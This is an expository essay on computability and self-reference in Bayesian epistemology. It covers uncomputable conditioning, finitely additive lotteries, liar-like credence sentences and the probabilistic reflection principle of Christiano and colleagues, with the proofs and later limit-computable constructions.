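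If we could approximate the right-hand side to within 1/10, we could tell whether f_n is 1, and therefore whether program n ever stops. Even the single credence P(N = 0 | X = 1/3) is uncomputable. It equals 1 divided by the sum of all the terms 5^-n · f_n, and three times that sum, written in base 5, has one digit for each program, with each digit being 2, 3 or 4.

Ackerman and colleagues show that no program computes the updated credences on any set of observations with a total probability above 5/6, so the problem is not limited to a few exceptional observations. They also construct a version in which the updated credences vary smoothly with the observation but still cannot be computed, so the result does not depend on jumps in the credences.

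The theorem rules out a universal inference method for probabilistic programming languages, in which users describe how data arise and software infers the causes from the data. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) gives the example as a short program in such a language.

Credences given an exact observation can be hard to approximate because a tiny probability may change them completely. Any finite approximation to the joint distribution leaves open an extra chance of, say, one in a trillion that X is exactly 1/3 and N is 7. If that chance exists and every other way of getting exactly 1/3 has probability zero, observing 1/3 makes it certain that N is 7.

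Noise removes this problem. Suppose a thermometer shows X = U + E, where U is the true temperature and E is an error that is independent of U and of everything else the agent wants to infer. Ackerman and colleagues prove that a program can compute the updated credences if the error has a bounded, computable density p_E, such as the usual bell curve. The program weights each possible temperature u by p_E(x − u), where x is the reading. An extra one-in-a-trillion chance of a particular temperature then has hardly any effect, because the noise spreads it over many readings. Updating is also computable if the observation comes from a suitable list of separate values that each have positive probability.

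However, an agent cannot use noise to compute the exact answer. As we add less noise to X in the halting example, the updated credences approach the noiseless ones, but no program can compute how little noise is enough for a given accuracy.

### A fair lottery over all the whole numbers

Agents may also disagree about the laws of probability. Under finite additivity, the credences in two incompatible events add up to the credence that one of them happens. Countable additivity extends this to infinite lists of incompatible events. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected countable additivity because it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. The credences in the tickets would have to be equal and add up to 1, but their total is infinite if each is positive and 0 if each is 0. With finite additivity alone, every ticket can have credence 0 while the agent is certain that some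 ticket will win.

Lopez-Wild argues that no program can compute credences that are only finitely additive. The stated theorem covers any countably generated algebra, which is a collection of events built up from a list of basic ones. The program receives each event as an endless code. For the lottery, suppose the code marks each ticket in turn as inside or outside a certain set, and the program has to print the probability that the winner is in that set. If the code keeps marking tickets as inside, the program must eventually print an estimate close to 1. But the tickets it has read about by then could be the only ones in the set, in which case the right answer is 0.

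The theorem needs a narrower statement because it depends on how sets are coded. Lopez-Wild takes the codes from the order topology, a notion of closeness based on which sets contain which. Such a code lists simpler sets, possibly infinite, that lie inside the given set or contain it. The sets that are finite or leave out only finitely many tickets form a countably generated algebra. For a set in this algebra, a program can print 0 once the code lists a finite set that contains it, and 1 once the code lists a set inside it that leaves out only finitely many tickets. One of these always happens, so the program computes the fair lottery on this algebra. The theorem's argument does work for codes that report membership ticket by ticket.

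### Whether rationality can require the uncomputable

In Lopez-Wild's computable Bayesian epistemology, real agents are exempt from standards that no program could meet, because "ought" implies "can". On this view, they don't have to be coherent about all of arithmetic or update correctly on every exact measurement.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends ideal standards. As Lopez-Wild presents the argument, anyone who lowers the standards must decide which limitations count as excuses. Most people would excuse a limited memory but not a bias or a habit of misreading statistics, and Carr sees no principled way to draw the line. David Thorstad replies that the fixed features of an agent's mind count, such as the size of its working memory, so the standard differs from one agent to the next. Lopez-Wild draws the same line for everyone, but counts a credence as within reach even if it takes longer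 than the age of the universe to compute.

Lopez-Wild also objects that ideal standards make everyone irrational, so they cannot distinguish a careful planner from someone who relies on horoscopes. A defender of ideals can answer that the planner comes closer. This works if we can measure the distance, but for coherence about arithmetic a program can do no better than converge in the limit. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence*, convergence guarantees little about the program's credences at any finite time, since it could assign 1/2 to every sentence for a billion years and still converge. In logical induction, we therefore judge a reasoner by how well its credences resist exploitation by efficient betting strategies over time.

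Those who lower the standards have to say what should replace them. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned both A and that A implies B. Lopez-Wild leaves open which rule an agent should follow when it cannot compute the correct update. Other parts of Bayesian theory do carry over to computable agents. In *Computable Qualitative Probability*, Lopez-Wild gives an algorithm that computes numerical probabilities from an agent's judgements about which events are more likely than others. In *Schnorr randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) prove that Bayesian learners converge on the truth in a computable sense. Their result applies when the true parameter value is random in a precise, computable sense and a further condition holds.

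## Sentences about their own probability

Some questions about an agent's credences would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power. They involve sentences that describe the agent's credence in those very sentences. The simplest example is the liar threshold sentence, which we will call X:

X: "My credence in X is below 1/2."

X resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is not true", but an outside observer who knows the agent's credence in X can tell whether X is true. For example, X is true if that credence is 0.3 and false if it is 0.7. Only the agent has difficulty, because whether X is true depends on the credence it settles on.

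Everyday situations can have the same structure. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss only promotes people who seem to lack confidence. Alice is very bad at pretending, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. If she knows all this, what should she believe about her chances?

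### How a sentence can refer to itself

The definition of X uses its own label, which may look like cheating. But an agent that can reason about whole numbers has such sentences in its language anyway, as long as it can also express statements about its credences. Logicians obtain them by numbering all sentences and templates, so that a statement about a sentence becomes a statement about a number. Consider this template:

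"My credence is below 1/2 in the sentence we get by filling the blank in template ___ with that template's own number."

Suppose this is template 5017. If we write 5017 in the blank, we get a sentence about the result of filling the blank in template 5017 with 5017. That result is the sentence we just wrote, so the sentence describes the agent's credence in that same sentence. The diagonal lemma, which Gödel's incompleteness theorems also rely on, generalizes this construction. It yields a sentence X for which Peano arithmetic proves that X is true if and only if the agent's credence in X is below 1/2.

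One could try to ban such sentences, for example by dividing the language into levels, each describing only credences in sentences from the levels below. Campbell-Moore objects that people use one notion of credence for all sentences, and that the usual restricted languages cannot easily express general claims such as "All tautologies have probability 1". Self-reference can also arise by accident. If a candidate says "I don't have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today" and then wins the election, the remark applies to itself.

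Andy Egan and Adam Elga suggested another solution in 2005. In their view, a rational agent should never accept that its opinion on some matter is reliably wrong, so Alice should not believe what she hears about her boss. Even if they are right about Alice, their solution doesn't work for X, because the connection between X and the agent's credence is a theorem of arithmetic.

### The contradiction

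Suppose the agent is coherent and certain of every true threshold statement about its own credences. We write P(A) for its credence in A, and T for the threshold statement "P(X) < 1/2".

1. Arithmetic proves that X and T are equivalent, so coherence requires P(X) = P(T).
2. Suppose P(X) is below 1/2. Then T is true, so the agent is certain of it, and P(T) = 1.
3. By step 1, P(X) = 1, which contradicts the supposition in step 2.
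4. Suppose instead that P(X) is at least 1/2. Then "not T" is true, so P(not T) = 1.
5. By coherence, P(T) = 1 − P(not T) = 0.
6. By step 1, P(X) = 0, which contradicts the supposition in step 4.

Such an agent cannot have any credence in X. The argument also works without full certainty. In a version by the philosopher Michael Caie, which Schechter describes in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, the agent only has to give a credence above 1/2 to whichever of T and "not T" is true. P(X) is then above 1/2 in step 3, instead of equal to 1, and below 1/2 in step 6, instead of equal to 0, so both contradictions remain. Schechter notes that the agent must still be able to tell perfectly whether a credence is above or below 1/2.

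None of the six steps depends on names or approximations. Suppose the agent stores every credence as an exact fraction and finds that its credence in X is 2/5. It can compare 2/5 with 1/2 and conclude that X is true. An observer could draw the same conclusion without changing the agent's credence, but the agent has to adjust its own credence in X to 1, which makes X false. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* derives its contradictions in a theory where all credences are fractions. Self-reference is therefore a second obstacle to exact self-knowledge, separate from the problem of comparing real numbers given only by approximations. It would remain even if the agent had a device that could compare any two real numbers exactly or decide whether any program halts.

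### A program that runs itself

An agent whose program can access its own code might try to settle X by predicting its own credence in X. The program runs a copy of itself on X, waits for the copy's answer, and prints 1 if that answer is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

The copy follows the same instructions, so it starts another copy, which starts another, and none of them prints a number. A faster computer would not help. If the program printed some number v, the copy would have printed v too, because it runs the same code on the same input. Then v would have to be 1 if it is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, which is impossible for any number.

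The program could limit the number of copies, with the last one returning 1/2. The copy that started it would then return 0, the one before that 1, and so on, alternating. With an odd number of copies the program prints 0, which makes X true, and with an even number it prints 1, which makes X false.

The program could instead print a fraction such as 2/5 without running itself. But then X is a fact about a computation that stops, and a coherent agent must be certain of all such facts, so its credence in X should have been 1. Coherence therefore already requires a program that prints its credences as exact fractions to be certain of true threshold statements.

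### A graph that misses the diagonal

We can draw the problem as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the agent's credence c in X, and the vertical axis shows the credence f(c) that would then be correct, which is 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false.

| Adopted credence c | Truth of X | Correct credence f(c) | Distance between c and f(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | true | 1 | 0.6 |
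| 0.49 | true | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | false | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | false | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | false | 0 | 1 |

The graph is a horizontal line at height 1 up to c = 1/2, where it drops to height 0 and stays there. A credence that stays correct once the agent has adopted it is a fixed point, a number c with f(c) = c. Fixed points are where the graph meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph is above the diagonal to the left of 1/2 and jumps below it at 1/2, so it never meets the diagonal and f has no fixed point.

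The test for "above 1/2" also fails because of a jump at 1/2, since no computable function has a jump. In that case the jump prevents a program from computing the answer to a threshold question, whereas for X it prevents an agent from having a correct credence.

Reaber explains in *Rational Feedback* why a rational agent needs a fixed point. Suppose a mind reader measures your credence c in some event and then sets the event's chance to f(c). If you know c and f, you also know the chance. Unless c is a fixed point of f, your credence differs from what you know the chance to be.

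Some functions have more than one fixed point. In a second example from Campbell-Moore, you can do a handstand exactly if your credence that you can is at least 1/2. This function also jumps, but upwards from 0 to 1, and both 0 and 1 are fixed points. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) describes a climber whose chance of leaping across a chasm always equals his confidence that he will make it, so every credence is a fixed point. In Bowen's version of the promotion story, Alice's chance is 1 − c, which has only one fixed point, 1/2.

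### Removing the jump

A continuous graph can't get from one side of the diagonal to the other without crossing it. For a single credence, this is easy to prove. The difference f(c) − c is at least 0 when c = 0 and at most 0 when c = 1, so if f is continuous, it is 0 somewhere in between or at an endpoint. For X, the difference drops from just over 1/2 to −1/2 at the jump and skips 0.

Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of credences. If a region of n-dimensional space is bounded, closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), then every continuous function from the region to itself has a fixed point. An agent's credences in n sentences form a point in an n-dimensional cube, which is such a region.

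To apply the theorem to our example, we have to smooth out the jump. Suppose a scanner measures the agent's credence that a lamp will light up, with a random error that is equally likely to be any number between −0.01 and 0.01. The lamp lights up if the reading is below 1/2. If c is below 0.49 the lamp is sure to light up, and if c is above 0.51 it is sure to stay dark. In between, the chance is

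f(c) = (0.51 − c) / 0.02.

The graph now has a steep slope instead of a jump, and it crosses the diagonal at c = 1/2, where f(c) = 0.01/0.02 = 1/2. An agent with this credence can know everything about the scanner and still have no reason to change that credence.

In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon used Brouwer's theorem to argue that election forecasters can normally publish a prediction that stays correct after voters react to it. Reaber considers a similar argument about beliefs. Real measurements are always slightly inexact, so a real mind reader would produce a continuous function, and cases like X might only arise for idealised agents. However, X refers directly to the exact credence, without any measurement. Reaber also points out that the continuity argument needs further conditions to extend to infinitely many credences.

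Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem can deal with the jump itself. It applies to a function F that assigns a set of acceptable values to each point of a bounded, closed and convex region. Each set must lie in the region, be convex and contain at least one point. The graph of F must be closed, meaning that it includes every point it comes arbitrarily close to. Under these conditions, some point c belongs to its own set F(c).

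The graph for X fails the last condition, because the upper line comes arbitrarily close to height 1 at c = 1/2 without including that point. We can repair it by filling the jump with a vertical segment:

- F(c) contains only 1 if c is below 1/2.
- F(c) contains every number from 0 to 1 if c is exactly 1/2.
- F(c) contains only 0 if c is above 1/2.

The segment crosses the diagonal at 1/2, so 1/2 is a fixed point. If only the missing endpoint were added, F(1/2) would contain 0 and 1 but nothing in between, so it would not be convex, and the graph would still miss the diagonal.

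With the vertical segment, any credence in X counts as correct when the agent's credence is exactly 1/2. X itself is false in that case, so the theorem solves a more lenient problem than the original. It also guarantees only that a fixed point exists, and finding one can be difficult.

### Whether rational credences can be incoherent

The contradiction requires both coherence and certainty about true threshold statements, so one option is to give up coherence. Caie argued for this in 2013, partly on grounds of accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the average squared difference between an agent's credences and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). In ordinary cases, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with a lower score whatever the facts are, which is a standard argument for coherence.

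Whether X is true depends on the agent's credence in X, so Caie proposes judging each possible set of credences by the score it would have if the agent adopted it.

| Credence in X | Credence in "not X" | Truth of X | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | true | 0.260 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.250 |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.125 |

The last row has the best score of all possible pairs, even though its credences add up to 1.5. The agent is certain of "not X", which is true, and has moved its credence in X as close to 0 as it can without making X true.

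Campbell-Moore replies that Caie's rule has much worse consequences than incoherence. Under the rule, the best credences are 1/2 in X and 0 in a trivially equivalent sentence such as "X or X". If we allow credences outside the range from 0 to 1, the best credence is sometimes negative. For the sentence "My credence in this sentence is above −1/4 and below 1/2", it is −1/4. We could ban negative credences, but the ban would need a justification other than accuracy.

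Caie's rule does not guarantee self-knowledge either. For the sentence "My credence in this sentence is at most 1/2", the rule recommends a credence of exactly 1/2. That makes the sentence true, so the agent gives a credence of only 1/2 to a true threshold statement about itself. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because one of Caie's own arguments against coherence is that it conflicts with self-knowledge.

 

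Campbell-Moore proposes that an agent should judge accuracy from the standpoint of the credences it already has. If its credence in X is 1/3, X is true, so a credence of 1 looks most accurate. Once it adopts that credence, X is false and 0 looks most accurate, so the agent keeps switching between 1 and 0. Betting doesn't settle which credence to have either, because a bookmaker who knows the agent's credence c in X can always win if the agent trades bets at the matching prices. When c is below 1/2, X is true, so the bookmaker pays c for a bet that returns 1 if X is true, and the agent loses 1 − c. Otherwise X is false, so the bookmaker sells the agent the same bet for c, and the agent loses c. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent should not bet according to its credences in such cases.

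### Credences without a single value

If no single number is stable, the agent's attitude to X might not be a single number. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) adapts Kripke's theory of truth, which leaves the liar sentence neither true nor false. In the adapted theory, some sentences have only a range of probabilities. The rule about self-knowledge applies only to threshold statements that the theory counts as true, which prevents the contradiction.

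The approach gives up some ordinary logic and probability theory. For instance, the agent is no longer certain that the liar sentence is either true or not true. The approach also fits poorly with a program that stores one number as its credence in X, because anyone can check whether that number is below 1/2.

Bowen argues that the agent should suspend judgement about X, and represents this attitude by a set of credences, called an imprecise credence. Such a set can be stable even when its members are not. If the set contains 0 and 1, correcting the 0 gives 1 and correcting the 1 gives 0, so the set stays the same. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* similarly uses indeterminate credences to find states that do not undermine themselves. For Bowen, however, suspending judgement is a definite attitude, and the set does not mean that it is vague which precise credence the agent has.

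Reaber objects that a mind reader can respond to imprecise credences too. Suppose the agent's credence is an interval, and the mind reader chooses the chance of the event after seeing the interval. Unless the interval runs from 0 to 1, the mind reader can pick a chance outside it, so only a completely noncommittal agent is safe. But that agent knows exactly what the chance is, and people usually defend imprecise credences for cases where the chances are unknown.

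A new sentence can also refer to the new attitude, as in "Either I suspend judgement about this sentence, or my credence in it is below 1/2". If the agent suspends judgement, the sentence is true, and an agent that knows its own attitude can work this out. Bowen accepts that such "revenge" problems arise and replies that the agent should have an indeterminate attitude to the new sentence, so that there is no fact about which set of credences it has. A further sentence can then mention indeterminate attitudes, and Bowen answers it with a further level of indeterminacy, in a series that never ends.

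### Giving up some self-knowledge

The remaining option is to keep coherence and single-valued credences but require less self-knowledge. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* investigates which principles a minimal theory of this kind can include. The theory cannot include the axiom that an agent who is less than certain of something is certain that they are less than certain of it. It also cannot include van Fraassen's Reflection, the rule of deferring to one's later credences, when the rule is applied to the agent's present credences. Van Fraassen had thought this part of his principle uncontroversial.

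The theory can consistently include the principle that if an agent is certain that it is certain of A, then it is certain of A. Such an agent can still be certain of A without being certain that it is.

Schechter shows that the paradox returns with one small additional requirement, that an agent give credence 0 to any combination of the form "A is true, and my credence in A is 0". Let L be the sentence "My credence in L is 0". The agent's credence in "L is true, and my credence in L is 0" must then be 0. Both halves of this combination are equivalent to L, so the agent's credence in L is also 0. L is therefore true, and we have proved it, but an agent should not give credence 0 to something it can prove. Schechter considers several replies and finds a drawback in each. Rejecting the requirement may be the best of them, but it comes close to giving up any general link between an agent's credences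 and its opinions about what they should be.

If we drop the link altogether, X is no longer a problem, but the agent may be badly wrong about itself. Coherence only requires its credence in X to equal its credence in "My credence in X is below 1/2". Both could be 0.3, in which case the agent would doubt a true statement about itself. Both could also be 1/2. Reaber describes this as the position of an agent that cannot tell which side of the threshold it is on. A rule that requires certainty only about open intervals, which leave out their endpoints, excludes 0.3 and allows 1/2.

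## Being right about oneself on open intervals

A coherent agent can be right about all its credences, including those in sentences that refer to themselves, if it only has to be right about open intervals. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved this in 2013. In the announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky recalls that the work began when Christiano brought the idea to a MIRI workshop. The group then spent a week proving that one version after another failed. On the day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that worked.

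Christiano and his colleagues wanted to know how an AI system could trust a successor it builds. A mathematical system can generally prove only that weaker systems are reliable, so each generation might have to trust less mathematics than the one before. Christiano suggested that an agent could assign probabilities to statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

### The rule and its converse

The construction starts with a background theory, such as Peano arithmetic or the standard axioms of set theory, and adds a new symbol for the agent's own credences. We have to distinguish the agent's actual credence in A, which is the number P(A), from a sentence in the agent's language that describes this number. Quotation marks will enclose such sentences. The reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors is then:

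If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

Under the open-interval rule, an agent whose credence in a sentence A lies strictly between a and b is certain that it does. The rule applies to all fractions a and b and to every sentence A, including sentences that contain the symbol for the agent's own credences. If the agent's credence in rain is 0.62, it is certain that this credence is between 0.6 and 0.7, and also between 0.6199 and 0.6201. It doesn't have to be certain that the credence is exactly 0.62. Campbell-Moore points out that a rule requiring certainty about the exact value conflicts with the laws of probability.

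The fractions may also be below 0 or above 1. An agent that is certain of A must therefore be certain that its credence in A is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, but it need not be certain that its credence is exactly 1. This avoids the contradiction that *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* derives for agents that are always certain of their own certainty.

The principle leads from facts about the agent to its beliefs, and coherence provides a rule in the other direction. Suppose P(A) lies outside the range from a to b, for example above b. Then b < P(A) < 2, so the agent is certain of "b < P(A) < 2". That sentence is incompatible with "a ≤ P(A) ≤ b", so the agent's credence in the second sentence is 0. The same argument works if P(A) is below a. Therefore:

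If P("a ≤ P(A) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(A) ≤ b.

For example, if the agent gives even a one-in-a-million chance to "My credence in rain is at least 0.6 and at most 0.7", then its credence in rain really is in that range.

The principle has strict inequalities and its converse has non-strict ones, and this difference prevents a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "My credence in G is below 1". If P(G) were below 1, the agent would be certain of "P(G) < 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1 after all. P(G) must therefore be 1, so the agent is certain of "P(G) < 1" although it is false.

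If the converse also had strict inequalities, the agent's certainty about "P(G) < 1" would imply that P(G) is below 1, and no credence in G would be possible. The actual converse implies only that P(G) is at most 1, which is true. Non-strict inequalities in both rules would not work either. A credence of 0.62 is at least 0.62 and at most 0.62, so the agent would have to be certain that it is exactly 0.62, as the exact rule requires.

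### The 30% sentence

Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with a sentence we will call W: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." W is a liar threshold sentence with a threshold of 0.3.

If the agent's credence in W were below 0.3, it would be certain of that, and therefore certain of W, so its credence would be 1. If its credence were above 0.3, it would be certain of that too, and its credence in W would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so its credence must be exactly 0.3. Neither argument applies there, because every open interval that contains 0.3 also contains numbers on both sides of it.

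The agent's opinions about its own credence in W are then as follows.

| Statement about the agent's credence in W | Agent's credence in the statement | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| It is above 0.2999 | 1 | yes |
| It is below 0.30001 | 1 | yes |
| It is between 0.31 and 0.4 | 0 | no |
| It is below 0.3 | 0.3 | no |
| It is at least 0.3 | 0.7 | yes |

The fourth statement is equivalent to W, so coherence requires a credence of 0.3 in it. In Yudkowsky's description, the agent thinks there is about a 30% chance that its credence is slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly over. The principle would also let the agent give some of the 70% to "exactly 0.3", but not all of its credence, because it would then be certain that W is false.

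For every positive whole number n, the agent is certain that its credence in W is not more than 1/n below 0.3. Yet it gives a credence of 0.3 to its credence in W being below 0.3. These opinions are strange because any ordinary number below 0.3 is more than 1/n below it for some n. The agent has credence 0 in each of these possibilities, but credence 0.3 that one of them holds.

This violates the Gaifman condition, which requires the credence that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the credence that one of the first n numbers has it. The agent must therefore allow for possibilities that contain additional, nonstandard numbers. In these possibilities, its credence in W can differ from 0.3 by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n.

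### Why such credences exist

So far we know what an agent that satisfies the principle would have to think about G and W, but not whether any agent can satisfy it for all sentences at once. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches a proof that some agent can. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem about functions that assign a set of acceptable values to each point.

The points are now complete sets of credences. The agent's language has infinitely many sentences, so each point has infinitely many coordinates, one for each sentence. The proof considers the region of all coherent points, and the version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions requires this region to have four properties:

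- It contains at least one point. The background theory is consistent, so there is some possibility in which all its axioms hold, and we can give credence 1 to the sentences that are true there and 0 to the others.
- It is convex, because the average of two coherent sets of credences is also coherent.
- It is closed. Each law of coherence is an equation about a few credences, and if a sequence of points satisfies an equation of this kind, so does its limit.
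- It is compact, which in infinitely many dimensions is a stronger requirement than being closed and bounded. Here it follows from Tychonoff's theorem, because every coordinate lies between 0 and 1.

Next, take any coherent agent P and list every true statement of the form "a < P(A) < b" about its credences. Let F(P) be the set of all coherent agents Q that are certain of everything on the list. These agents are right about P but may be wrong about themselves. The reflection principle requires an agent to be right about itself in this way, so we need a fixed point of F, meaning an agent P that belongs to F(P).

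To apply the theorem, we have to check three things about F.

First, F(P) must never be empty. Given P, we take a possibility in which the axioms hold and let the new symbol stand for P's actual credences. Then everything on the list is true. Let Q assign credence 1 to every sentence that is true in this possibility and 0 to every other sentence. Then Q is coherent and right about P.

This step works because the new symbol does not appear in the axioms, so it can stand for any credences. In the comments on the announcement, Christiano gives an example of an axiom that would make the step fail, namely that there is a set S such that, for every x, the credence in "x is in S" equals the credence in "x is not in x". If x is S itself, the credence in "S is in S" must equal the credence in "S is not in S", so both must be 1/2. Most coherent agents P have some other credence in "S is in S", and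 for any such P, no coherent Q could accept the axiom and be right about P.

Second, F(P) must be convex. If two agents are certain of everything on the list, any average of their credences also assigns credence 1 to everything on it.

Third, the graph of F must be closed. Suppose the agents P_1, P_2, P_3, ... approach P, the agents Q_1, Q_2, Q_3, ... approach Q, and each Q_n is right about P_n. We have to show that Q is right about P. If P(A) lies strictly between a and b, then so does P_n(A) once n is large enough. All these Q_n are certain of "a < P(A) < b", so their limit Q is too.

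This last step fails for intervals that include their endpoints. Suppose P_n(A) is 0.3 + 1/(n + 3), so that the limit P(A) is 0.3. Each Q_n can assign probability 1 to the claim that the credence in A is above 0.3, and then Q does too. But P(A) is at most 0.3, so a rule that covered intervals with their endpoints would require Q to assign probability 1 to the claim that the credence in A is at most 0.3.

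All the conditions hold, so some agent P belongs to F(P). If P(X) is exactly 1/2 for the liar threshold sentence X, the agents in F(P) can have any credence in X. This produces the vertical segment that we added to the graph by hand.

The theorem would be trivial if the principle applied only to sentences without the new symbol, because credences of 0 and 1 would then be enough. Sentences such as X rule out this trivial solution when the principle applies to all sentences. An early draft stated the restricted version, and a reader noticed the problem. The proof already covered all sentences, so only the wording of the theorem was wrong.

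### How much the agent gives up

Christiano wrote in the same discussion that he would prefer an agent that could make exact statements about its credences, but that the loss seemed "modest". He compared it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between stored real numbers. The comparison seems fair to me, because an agent that knows its credences only through approximations can't in general determine whether one of them is exactly 0.3, so it loses little under the principle.

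One reader objected that the principle runs in only one direction. Tarski's condition for a truth predicate, "A if and only if 'A' is true", has two directions, and several theories of truth avoid the liar paradox by keeping only one. Some of these theories count too many sentences as true, and others too few. A rule that only specifies when the agent must be certain might have the first problem, so the reader asked whether an agent could satisfy it trivially by being certain of every statement of the form "a < P(A) < b".

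Christiano replied that coherence rules this out, since an agent cannot be certain both that a credence is below 0.4 and that it is above 0.6. He also pointed to the converse rule. The reader accepted this but noted that the agent still believes some strict inequalities that are false. When the agent concludes that a credence is below 1, as with the sentence G, an observer should read this as "at most 1".

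The original paper makes a larger claim, suggesting that a credence can partly take over the role of a truth predicate and that Tarski's theorem is in some sense "an artifact of the infinite precision demanded by reasoning about ..." (quoted in the walkthrough). Giving up that precision does avoid the contradiction, but credence 1 is not a substitute for truth, since the agent has credence 1 in G, which is false. The blog post *Infinitesimally False* accepts a similar restriction. Its theory of truth allows infinitesimal differences between truth values but cannot handle sentences that test for an exact value.

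Infinitesimal errors can also affect decisions. Another reader of the announcement considered an agent choosing between two options. Let H be the sentence "My credence in H is below 0.1", so that the agent's credence in H is 0.1. The first option pays $10 if H is false and nothing if H is true, and the second always pays $5. An agent with a credence of 0.1 in H should value the first option at $9 and take it.

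However, the principle allows an agent to be certain that it will take the second option, for a reason that seems sensible to the agent. Its credence that it will take the first option is 0, so its credence in H on that supposition would be 0 divided by 0. But the agent may believe that both credences are infinitesimal and positive, and their ratio could then be anything from 0 to 1. If it believes that the ratio is above 1/2, it values the first option at less than $5. An infinitesimal error about its own credences can therefore decide its choice, because it divides one of them by the other. A reply in the discussion reports similar problems and concludes that the principle is too weak here, because it does not constrain what the agent believes on suppositions to which it gives credence 0.

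### A version that a program can approach in the limit

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a suitable agent exists, but the proof does not construct one. No program can approximate coherent credences about arithmetic, so a limit-computable agent is the best we can hope for. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen (2015) construct one in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*.

Their agent also refers to itself more concretely. In the original theorem, the symbol for the agent's credences has no definition. An agent with access to its own code could describe its credences as the results of a particular procedure, and Christiano had asked whether an agent could be right about its credences when it describes them this way.

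Kakutani's theorem may not apply, because the background theory may be able to prove facts about the procedure. Suppose it proves that the procedure gives sentence A a credence of 0.2, and let P be a coherent agent whose credence in A is 0.7. To be right about P, another agent would have to be certain that the procedure's credence in A is between 0.6 and 0.8. But a coherent agent is also certain of everything the background theory proves, including that this credence is 0.2. No coherent agent can be certain of both, so the set F(P) is empty and the theorem does not apply.

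Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen solve this by hiding the procedure's behaviour from the background theory. The procedure has access to its own definition and works in two steps:

1. Search for a proof in the background theory that the procedure does not behave in some particular way, for instance that its credence in A is not between 0.6 and 0.8. If such a proof exists, do exactly what it rules out.
2. If no such proof exists, output credences that are a fixed point of F.

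The first step never finds a proof, as long as the background theory is consistent. If it found one, the procedure would behave in the way that the proof rules out. The background theory could also prove this, because the search up to that point is a finite computation, so the theory would be inconsistent. Because the theory cannot rule out any finite description of the procedure's behaviour, the set F(P) is never empty, and a fixed point exists. The trick resembles the remedy for the $5 and $10 puzzle, in which an agent does something else whenever it becomes too sure of its next action.

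To find a fixed point, the procedure accepts or rejects sentences about a hypothetical fixed point one by one, as in the earlier construction of limit-computable coherent credences. It then reads off the credence in A from accepted sentences of the form "a < P(A) < b", with a and b increasingly close together. If the accepted sentences describe a credence infinitesimally below 0.3, the procedure outputs 0.3, the real number to which the intervals converge.

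The procedure needs answers to halting questions to determine whether the search in step 1 ever succeeds and whether each new sentence is consistent with the earlier ones. A program without these answers can treat every search as failing until it succeeds and then revise its credences, so the credences are limit-computable.

Hiding the procedure leaves the background theory able to prove almost nothing about it. The theory cannot even rule out that the procedure gives credences above 0.9 to both "7 is prime" and "7 is not prime". We can prove that the procedure is coherent, but only by assuming that the background theory is consistent, which the theory itself cannot prove. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen admit that this weakens the main reason for wanting such a definition, which was to let an agent use the theory to reason about its own credences.

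A commenter on their post is less worried, and argues that the agent can learn about itself from observation as long as it does not start out certain of falsehoods about itself. The commenter says the next step is to find an agent that satisfies a reflection principle and gives that principle a credence above 0. No agent can do both for the open-interval principle.

### Why the agent cannot endorse the principle

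Let K be the sentence "My credences are coherent, and whenever one of them lies strictly between two fractions, I am certain that it does". K is true of every agent in the original theorem, but none of them can give K a positive credence. The sentence G, "My credence in G is below 1", shows why.

1. We saw that a coherent agent that satisfies the principle must have credence 1 in G. The background theory can carry out that argument too, so it proves that K implies "P(G) = 1".
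2. If P(G) = 1, then G is false. The theory therefore proves that K and G cannot both be true.
3. By coherence, P(G) is at most 1 − P(K).
4. If P(K) is positive, P(G) is therefore below 1.
5. But the agent is coherent and satisfies the principle, so P(G) = 1. This contradicts step 4, so P(K) must be 0.

The agent is therefore certain that K is false, although K is true. Updating doesn't help, because conditioning on evidence with a positive credence leaves a credence of 0 unchanged. This also blocks a plan for building agents that increasingly trust themselves by repeatedly conditioning on their own reliability.

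The problem is in the second half of K. If the background theory is true of the ordinary whole numbers, we can also require, in the definition of F, that Q assign probability 1 to the statement that P is coherent, and the proof still works. The resulting agent is correctly certain that its credences are coherent but wrongly certain that they violate the reflection principle somewhere.

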